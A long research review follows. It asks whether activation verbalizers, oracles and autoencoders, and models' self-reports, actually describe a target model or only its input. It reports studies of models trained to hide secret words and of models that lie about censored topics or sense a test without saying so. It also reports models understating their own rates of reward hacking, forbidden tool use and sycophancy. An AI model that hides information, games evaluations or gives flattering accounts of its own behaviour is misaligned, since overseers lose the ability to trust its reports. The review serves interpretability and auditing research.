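They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could have achieved most of that score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

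Training a probe on random labels only measures what the probe can memorise. A selective probe may still be reading something obvious from the input, and a probe trained on another network's activations might do equally well.

The control also assumes that the probe has no prior knowledge, but a verbalizer does. If a verbalizer recovers the words "United States" from the target's activations, it can name the dollar as the currency without extracting anything else about the target. It would do badly if researchers assigned currencies to countries at random, so its selectivity would be high even though it had answered from its own knowledge.

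### How verbalizers receive activations

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, copies one of the target's activations into a language model while that model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The model's continuation is the description. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) instead trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and inserts the activations for every word of the input at once.

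Activation oracles use the same idea with broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. These included questions about a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), yes/no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words before or after the passage the activations came from. The researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own activations at placeholders in the oracle's prompt.

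Natural language autoencoders explain activations without needing questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

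In most of this work, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. That makes the activations easier to read, but it also gives the verbalizer nearly all of the target's knowledge.

### The same questions without activations

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT on a task that earlier studies had used to show that verbalizers work. The target reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Other questions ask which sport an athlete plays or which company makes a product. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any activations.

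| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the text baseline on average, though LIT did better on some questions. For Llama, LIT scored 0.84 on athletes' sports, compared with the baseline's 0.76, but 0.45 on foods' countries of origin, compared with the baseline's 0.58.

The verbalizers may have used more than the text, but the task can't show whether they did, because anyone with the text could do equally well. A verbalizer never sees the text directly, so the objection also depends on the activations containing enough of it.

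To check this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into the text that produced them. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. Given the activations for every word, this method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT.

With only one activation, the reconstructions were worse, and their best average was about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had an advantage because it inserts the activation at every layer in turn and counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. With a single attempt, using an activation from the same layer as the reconstruction, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

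### Targets and verbalizers that know different things

In both of these tests, a verbalizer would usually give the same answer whether it read the target's knowledge or relied on its own. Li and colleagues therefore made a third test, PersonaQA, in which the answers would differ. They invented people and trained the target on biographies and interviews that mentioned each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The verbalizer had no such training, so it could learn these facts only from the target's activations.

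In the first version of the test, the attributes suited the names, so a verbalizer could often guess a person's country from the name alone. The second version shuffled the attributes between people. The third used made-up attributes as well as made-up people. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
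| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Made-up attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's accuracy on people's countries fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the attributes were shuffled. When the verbalizer was given activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names. Patchscopes did better on shuffled attributes, mainly because of sports and board games. These have few plausible answers, and Patchscopes makes many attempts, so it is more likely to be right by chance.

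The researchers then reversed the mismatch. They taught the verbalizer about a new set of made-up people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. LIT averaged 0.24 when the target had learned the same facts and 0.27 when the target had never encountered these people. Some of both scores must be luck, since guessing among ten answers would be right 10% of the time, but the verbalizer did no worse when the target hadn't learned the facts.

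The text-only baseline shows that a verbalizer could have succeeded without reading the target's knowledge, and the reconstruction experiment shows how. Only the mismatch control shows which source the verbalizer used, because it makes the two explanations predict different answers. For the same reason, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently, then checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's response.

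The control gives stronger evidence that verbalizers substitute their own knowledge than that they can't read the target's. A target may be able to state a person's favourite drink when asked but not retrieve it every time it reads the person's name. On the version with at most ten answers, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have contained little information about the answer for a verbalizer to read.

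A verbalizer from another model family would be a natural way to create a mismatch, but for now it can barely read the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, it averaged 0.08 on the original task, compared with 0.64 when Llama verbalized its own. The Transluce team's outside explainers also read activations poorly without a good adapter.

### Information that is not in the text

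Activation oracles gave more encouraging results. Karvonen and his coauthors trained each oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then applied it to copies of that model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further. The oracle's training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, and the facts it had to find existed only in the fine-tuned copy's weights.

One test used a new version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes, and the target read only "My name is" and a name. Oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles found information that the text could not have supplied. But the open targets correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so an auditor would learn much more by asking the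 targets directly.

Asking the target is less useful if it has learned to keep a secret. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.

They also tried subtracting out the text's influence. They trained models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, ran each trained model and its original on the same innocuous prompt, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The subtraction should remove much of what the activations convey about the prompt. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the extra training. A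 specialised earlier method did equally well.

### The text-inversion objection

The main objection is that an activation oracle may only be recovering the text near the activation, which *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls text inversion. About 600,000 of the oracle's million training examples involve words near the activation, so it should be good at this. If a target has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle says the target is uncertain about it, the oracle may have read the uncertainty or only the topic.

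The researchers tested this with identical words from different situations. Qwen3-32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing necessary information, such as a swimming pool's length and width. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either case. They gave the oracle the activations for each phrase from both cases and asked about missing information. The oracle classified both cases the same way in 53 of the 54 pairs and never identified what was missing.

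We would expect this from text inversion, but the activations for such a phrase might not encode whether the problem was complete. The researchers don't report a probe that could detect the difference, so the test doesn't show that the oracle missed information that was there.

In another test, they asked the oracle why Qwen was about to change its approach to an arithmetic problem. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about half of these remained after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They also edited Qwen's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to change its approach, while keeping the words at the tested point the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

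*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, lists the oracle's own knowledge as a separate problem from text inversion. Qwen models know about politically sensitive events in China but often refuse to discuss them or lie about them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it knows about these events too. On some of these topics, it revealed more censored information without any activations than with them. Oracle training had apparently weakened the censorship, so an apparent discovery about the target could come from the oracle itself.

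One experiment had the opposite result. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, too little to change its writing noticeably. A language model that read the output found nothing unusual, while the oracle detected the change. The researchers had put a strong signal in the activations, but the oracle couldn't have found it by recovering the text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of the negative results understate what oracles can do. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes/no question. On a test of whether a user's opinion had swayed the target, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when that was the right answer than when it was wrong, with an AUC of 0.83.

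That correction only partly addresses Jakkli and colleagues' findings, because their best result on a similar test, 0.60, was already an AUC. But that test used only 20 prompts, so the estimate is very rough.

Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles answer better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With those 50, it scored higher than Qwen3-8B did when reading the full text.

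To discourage text inversion during training, they had another model split the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. Replacing the older question set with this one raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. But an oracle that starts as a copy of the target might still recover the text of the first part and predict how it would continue, much like the self-simulation Binder and colleagues proposed.

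### Secret words behind identical text

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains when activations can tell an observer more than the input text does. A model's weights and input determine its activations, so an observer who knew both could calculate the activations and would learn nothing from seeing them. An observer who has only the text can learn more from the activations, because they also carry information about the weights. A good test of whether an explainer describes the model or its input therefore keeps the text the same and changes the weights.

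Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with Taboo models. They took four open models that already had natural language autoencoders and trained three copies of each to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied the original verbalizers without further training. Across the 12 copies, the explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions (words or parts of words) in the text.

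Some of those positions might have contained hints, so the researchers also analyzed just the text that was identical for all three copies of a model. This text consisted of the prompts asking for the secret, which contained none of the three words, and the formatting around them. The explanations for this text contained the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's knowledge can explain this difference, because both were the same for every copy.

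This is the clearest evidence that verbalizers can describe something specific to a target, but the conditions were favourable. Training a model on a single secret may leave an unusually strong trace, and a goal or habit that developed naturally could be much harder to read. The researchers also knew which three words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice the word among everything else in the explanations.

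### Oracles that learn not to read

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle reads a secret-keeping model worse after training on that model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words. They then compared oracles trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, from a copy with a different secret than the model under test, and from a copy with the same secret.

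For copies trained only to give hints, the first oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, the second 71% and the third 35%. The third kind could still find other words, so it was not simply a worse oracle. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

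A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the secret word well above chance. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more probable again. The oracle probably learned to disregard the secret because it was present throughout training but rarely helped to answer a question.

A verbalizer's failure to report hidden information is therefore poor evidence that the target has none. The failures on PersonaQA and on the neutral phrases are also harder to interpret, because the verbalizers may have received information that they had not learned to report.

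### Shuffled evidence

Natural language autoencoders face the same objection as oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably score well on the tasks they use to track a verbalizer's progress. They use these tasks only to compare autoencoders with one another. Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method and says in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that its outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

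The most important use of these explanations so far is to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. On 7 of those 10 sets, Claude never voiced any suspicion.

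But text written for a test often looks like a test, so a verbalizer could mention an evaluation just by describing the text. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic generally lowered the rate, as both explanations predict. Among 50 coding sessions from ordinary use, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

A steering experiment is better evidence. The researchers kept the prompts the same and changed Claude's activations. The explanations mentioned evaluations more often when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they subtracted it. Steering can also change what Claude writes, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out that the explanations came from the text.

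Denamganaï measured how much an explanation helps a reader pick the true summary of a conversation over close rivals that change one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Some rivals may sound less plausible, so even a reader with irrelevant evidence can do better than chance. The measure corrects for this in the same way as Mayne and colleagues' normalized simulatability gain, using as its baseline the reader's score with shuffled evidence, such as the explanation of a different conversation. A gain of 25% means that the reader's score with the real evidence is a quarter of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

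For Qwen2.5-7B, readers could identify which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. But when a language model used the explanations to choose between a true summary and similar false ones, it gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it gained 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%. So the explanations depended on the particular input but lost most of its details.

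These summaries were about the conversation, so the transcript was bound to be the best source. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether explanations could reveal if a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript doesn't settle. He checked the hint's effect by running the model again without it. A linear probe could detect this effect in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. When readers could no longer rely on knowing the right answers, they learned little about the hint's effect from the explanations. Here, unlike in the test with neutral phrases, the probe shows that the information was available.

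### Confabulated details

Many of the details in these explanations are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split explanations from four released autoencoders into separate claims and checked each claim against the text. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% (Gemma-3-27B) and 93% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

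When the researchers trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved, but the explanations also became more informative. The researchers measured informativeness by asking a language model a question about a text and giving it either the matching explanation or the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. Early in training, the matching explanation made the right answer about two to three times as probable as the other explanation did. After a few hundred training steps, it made the right answer about three to eleven times as probable.

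Both can be true because the reward depends only on how well the second model rebuilds the activation. The second model can infer from an invented Korean king that the text is about Korean history. Denamganaï makes the more general point that if the verbalizer swapped the meanings of its words and the second model learned the same swap, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would draw false conclusions.

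However, the confabulation rate can't show whether an explanation describes the model. The check compares each claim with the text, so a true statement about the target's hidden goal would count as unsupported. A verbalizer could get a perfect score by repeating the input.

Repetition is some evidence that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more often true. On a Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19% of the items but raised accuracy from 47% to 94%. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, since a verbalizer may consistently report its own knowledge.

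### What each control rules out

Each control removes a different explanation for a verbalizer's success.

| Control | What success rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only input: the same model answers from the text without activations | The text alone was enough for that model | Verbalizer training improved its answers, without any extra information from the target |
| Shuffled activations: the evidence comes from a different input | The question or the wording of the options gave the answer away | The verbalizer recovered the text |
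| Mismatched knowledge: the target knows facts that the verbalizer doesn't | The verbalizer answered from its own knowledge | The answer could be guessed from the text, unless the facts are arbitrary |
| Changed weights: differently trained targets read the same text | The text or the verbalizer's knowledge produced the difference | An observer could have learned the same thing from the target's behaviour |

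Changing the target's weights swaps the target without retraining the explainer. This is the strongest of the four tests because only the target differs, but it doesn't check for privileged access in the sense used for self-prediction. A Taboo model gives hints about its secret word, so someone who played the game with it might work out the word without seeing any activations.

Karvonen and colleagues come closest to making that comparison. On three tests with secret-keeping models, their oracle beat every earlier method that used activations. On one of the three, it did worse than a text-only method, in which the researchers had the model complete a message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

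## When a model describes its own behaviour, is the description about that model?

The easiest way to find out how a model behaves is to ask it, without any extra training. So far, the self-descriptions models give this way have mostly fit other models about as well. Researchers have tested this by comparing a model's answers with other models' behaviour, and by asking the same question about AI models in general.

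### Grammar judgments and sentence probabilities

Most self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows the model's true internal state. The grammar experiment by Song and colleagues avoids this problem because researchers can calculate the exact probability that a model assigns to a sentence.

They measured each model's preferences between pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways. The direct preference comes from the probabilities:

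direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the stated preference, they asked the model which sentence was better and told it to answer "1" or "2":

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

They averaged this over both orders of the sentences and used eight different prompts.

The researchers checked whether a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences better than they matched a near-twin's. The near-twins were versions of the model OLMo-2 with different random starting points.

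The analysis covered 294 of the 1,048 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. The models usually chose the grammatical sentence, both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned, so they understood the question. But the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, and only 0.03 better than those of an unrelated one.

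The researchers also adjusted for how similar each pair's direct preferences were. A model's stated preferences then matched the direct preferences of unrelated models slightly better than its own. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, also found no self-advantage. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models couldn't agree just by knowing the right answer.

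### The limits of comparing near-twins

Comparing a model with its near-twin removes the effect of similarity but makes self-knowledge hard to detect. Suppose the twins' direct preferences correlate at 0.95. If one twin's answers drew only on its own probabilities, and correlated with them at 0.25, they would still correlate with the other twin's at about 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24. An experiment of this size would probably miss a difference of 0.01.

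The OLMo-2 twins' direct preferences did not differ significantly from perfect agreement, so the twin comparison alone is weak evidence against introspection. The less similar models provide stronger evidence, because a model that reported its own probabilities should have matched those models' probabilities noticeably worse.

Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also stresses that their conclusion rests on null results.

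### Reports of temperature

A model gives each possible next word a probability. A low temperature makes the output less random by making the most probable words even more probable, and a high temperature does the opposite. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. The model does not receive the temperature as an input, so a correct report of the temperature might look like introspection.

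In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's description of its own behaviour can be about that model. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". The temperature had affected the report through its effect on the sentence.

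By contrast, they do not count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. It was most plausibly an imitation of how people describe their writing.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues object that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but the person only read an instrument that anyone could read. Similarly, a model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote is using evidence that anyone could read.

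They ran the experiment with "crazy" sentences described earlier on four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models also nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence, and three of the four reported high temperatures more often after sentences about fictional creatures, such as unicorns, than after sentences about elephants.

The model that wrote a sentence was no better at judging the sentence's sampling temperature than the other models were. But no model did better than chance, so the experiment had little power to detect privileged access. It does show that the success in the elephant example did not reflect a reliable ability.

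The disagreement over how to define introspection matters less to an auditor. Even if a report inferred from the text counts as introspection, the auditor could have made the same inference without asking the model.

### Labels taken from activations

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment on whether models can report their activations. Researchers had labelled sentences about everyday actions according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, which seemed to require access to those activations.

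Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' words before any layer of the network had processed them. This classifier did at least as well as the model on labels based on the main direction in which the activations varied. Other labels came from a probe trained to recognise immoral actions. When the researchers trained that probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

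The model could therefore have succeeded by working out what the labelled sentences had in common. The result with shuffled labels doesn't rule out that the model had access to its activations, because an arbitrary pattern may be harder to report than a meaningful one.

### "You" and "AI agents in general"

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour on the nine evaluations described earlier. They had twelve entries, six from smaller models and six from frontier models. In the basic question, they described a situation and asked the model in how many out of 100 "situations like this" it would take a certain action.

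They scored the answers by correlation, as they did the cross-model mean. A model that gave the same answer for every condition scored zero. They also asked a generic-subject question, which replaces "you" with capable AI agents in general. If the model has information specific to itself, it should score higher when the question is about "you".

| Information provided | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves | Outside analyst |
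|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

More information made the predictions more accurate, but asking about "you" did not. With the exact items shown, the difference between the self and generic questions could easily be due to chance.

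Given the same records of past behaviour, the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the models' behaviour better than the models did themselves. It might have been better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. Models predicted held-out behaviour as well from another model's record (+0.25) as from their own (+0.24). Apparently the useful information was in the record, and a model had no advantage in reading its own.

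Other models' answers about themselves did best, but averaging gave them an advantage. A fairer test compares one model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time.

### Whose behaviour the answers fit

Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. When the exact items were shown, and excluding models that gave the same answer throughout, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. The difference of +0.02, the self-advantage, serves the same purpose as the two-way contrast in explainer swaps.

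Even this small advantage was unstable. It was +0.21 for using forbidden tools and +0.17 for exam accuracy on the development data, but −0.11 and +0.03 on the final test.

The generic question can't settle the matter by itself, because a model asked about AI agents in general might work out what it would do and report that. Some evidence suggests that models do this. When the researchers showed models exam questions and asked them to predict a named model's accuracy, the predictions fitted the predicting models' own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models also kept predicting their own behaviour.

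So a model may base its answers on its own behaviour whichever question it gets, and answers to the two questions could score equally well for that reason. The comparison across models addresses this problem, because if models were mostly reporting their own behaviour, their answers should have fitted that behaviour much better than other models', whatever the wording.

The descriptions of the situations also used the word "you", which might have prompted models to simulate themselves even when the final question was generic. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and compared the two questions again. The difference was +0.01 when models had only a description and −0.01 when they also had the exact items.

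They then compared each model's answers about AI agents in general with its answers about "you". A model with self-knowledge should give a higher estimate for "you" in conditions where it takes the action more often than other models do, and a lower estimate where it takes it less often. The shifts in the models' estimates had no detectable relationship with how each model's behaviour differed from that of the others.

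### A small signal beyond shared behaviour

One result is consistent with some self-knowledge. The researchers calculated how well each model's answers predicted its behaviour after accounting for the cross-model mean. This partial correlation was +0.04, which could be chance, when models answered from a description alone, and +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) when they saw the exact items.

The signal came mainly from two evaluations, one on treating applicants differently by demographic group and one on abandoning correct answers when a user objects. The signal might come from self-knowledge or from reading the items well. For example, a model could notice that an item is unusually persuasive, which would help it predict how most AI models behave, including some that the small comparison pool represents poorly. This would appear in the partial correlation as information beyond the cross-model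 mean.

### A flattering bias

Asking about "you" reliably shifted the models' estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves slightly higher estimates.

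Much of this difference came from flat denials. When judging individual items, models often gave a rate of exactly zero for themselves and a higher rate for AI agents in general, but rarely the reverse. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "would you" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question prompts an estimate of how often something happens.

Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly made some denials stronger. In the reward-hacking test, a smaller Gemini model estimated that it would take the higher-scoring option 75% of the time. When the question included an explanation that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, the model's estimate fell to zero.

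Denial also makes the correlation of +0.04 harder to interpret, because a model that always reports a rate of zero earns no credit even if it knows more than it admits. Asking models which of two situations was more likely to make them take the action raised the correlation to +0.22, since they no longer had to admit to a rate. Another method let models report only how many actions on a list they would take, so that no answer revealed a particular action, but this did not help. Models might still be withholding knowledge, but the researchers found no general way to elicit it.

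The bias is measured against the generic answer, which isn't always closer to the truth. On reward hacking, models underestimated their own average rate by 2 points when they had just a description, while their generic estimates were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the generic question removed much of the underestimation but had a slightly larger average error (27 points against 25). Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question because it avoids most of the flattering bias and ranks the conditions at least as well. An auditor who needs the actual rate should measure some behaviour before trusting either answer.

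### Answers given in the same conversation

Some studies find that self-reports predict behaviour fairly well, but this can happen because the model sees its own report before it acts. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they planned to take risks in a card game, and then measured their behaviour. They repeated the test with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts to see whether behaviour changed along with the self-reports.

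When the self-report questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at +0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to −0.07. The self-reports were fairly consistent between the two settings but the behaviour was not, apparently because the models had been influenced by the questions they had just answered.

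The correlation for honesty fell only from +0.67 to +0.53, so some self-reports remained informative. But only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The result for honesty also does not show that the reports were specific to each model. Comparing one model's reports with another's behaviour under the same settings would help test that.

The type of question also mattered. Models' answers to questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about their behaviour, even within one conversation. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had found that models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict what they did. People's traits also predict specific actions only weakly, so a poor result on a personality questionnaire doesn't show that a model would fail on more specific questions.

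### Training that changes the behaviour

Training can improve self-reports, but it can also change the behaviour they describe. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how strongly they leaned towards answering "yes" to different kinds of question. All four became better at predicting this tendency on new kinds of question.

After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed the most. The researchers say its predictions also partly described its old behaviour, but their table shows correlations of 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with its old. Checking whether a model's description is still accurate after training requires measuring its behaviour again.

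Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22, but predictions of Llama based on the cross-model mean also improved, by 0.13. Llama had become more like other models, so only about 0.09 of its gain could reflect better self-knowledge.

### Frontier models and long tasks

The evidence on frontier models is weaker. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval of −0.12 to +0.17, which is compatible with either no improvement or a useful one. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to rule out an advantage of more than 0.05, but the interval was too wide. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports, though this trend was not statistically significant either.

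Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests. GPT-5.5, for example, never used a forbidden tool in the final test, so its self-reports had no variation to predict. The researchers excluded such cases and compared frontier models with smaller ones on only four evaluations. They also couldn't tell whether the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

In tests where the model acts as an agent, the exact item shows it only the opening situation. The model may therefore predict its behaviour poorly because the interaction is long, and an outside observer would find it hard to foresee too. The five evaluations with short exchanges give clearer evidence that models lack self-knowledge, because in those the model sees everything that defines the task.

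### Single answers and general tendencies

These null results are compatible with the self-advantage that Binder and colleagues found. Part of that advantage may come from similarity, and it appeared only in models trained to predict their own behaviour.

The studies also asked different questions. Binder and colleagues asked about one response to one prompt, such as its second character, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a behaviour would occur across many situations. To compare the two abilities, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 questions about single responses, like Binder's, and then tested them on both kinds of question.

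| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after training | Self-report correlation, before and after | Correlation with exact items shown, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | +0.18, +0.19 | +0.45, +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | +0.13, +0.20 | +0.23, +0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | +0.03, −0.03 | +0.20, +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | +0.02, +0.04 | +0.40, +0.33 |

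The models became much better at predicting single responses, but hardly any better at predicting their general tendencies. This experiment compared them with a majority-answer baseline of 38% to 43% and included no cross-trained models, so it shows that models can be trained to predict single responses, but not that this ability depends on privileged access.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its next response while it processes the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report information already in its activations. But its activations may not contain the rate of a behaviour across many situations. To report that rate, the model would have to simulate many cases and count the results, or memorise a rate for each type of situation.

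However, having the information is not enough for a model to report it. Models compute the probabilities of sentences too, but Song and colleagues found no sign that untrained models could report their own probabilities.

A probe could help test the hypothesis. If it could predict a model's general tendencies from the model's activations during a question about those tendencies, the model would have the information but not report it. Researchers would need to compare the result with that of a probe on another model's activations, because the signal might only describe how AI models usually behave.

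## What do tests on unseen models and planted behaviours add?

An explainer's success at predicting a model it has never encountered is hard to interpret, because without any record of that model, the explainer is probably relying on the task or on what models have in common. For example, Xiao and colleagues' general predictor judged two unfamiliar models about as well as specialists did. Stronger evidence that an explainer models the target would be predictions that improve as it sees more of the target's behaviour.

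### The evidence curve

Researchers can measure this improvement by testing the explainer repeatedly, giving it more of the target's past behaviour each time. An evidence curve plots the explainer's accuracy against the amount of behaviour it has seen. The first point, where the explainer has seen none of that behaviour, is the baseline.

Suppose half of all models give in to a user's objection 80% of the time, and the other half do so 20% of the time. A predictor given these figures but no responses from the target will be right half the time. If it is given one response from the target and predicts the same response again, it will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. With more observations, it can predict whichever response was more common. Now suppose that every model gives in 80% of the time.

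| Past responses seen | Accuracy if there are two kinds of model | Accuracy if all models are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| Very many | 80% | 80% |

With plenty of evidence, the predictor scores 80% in both cases. Knowing the target accounts for 30 of those points in the first case and none in the second. The last column is for a predictor that already knows how models behave and keeps predicting that the target will give in.

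A flat curve doesn't show that an explainer can't model a target, because there may be nothing specific to that target to learn. The test therefore works best on behaviours that are largely specific to the target.

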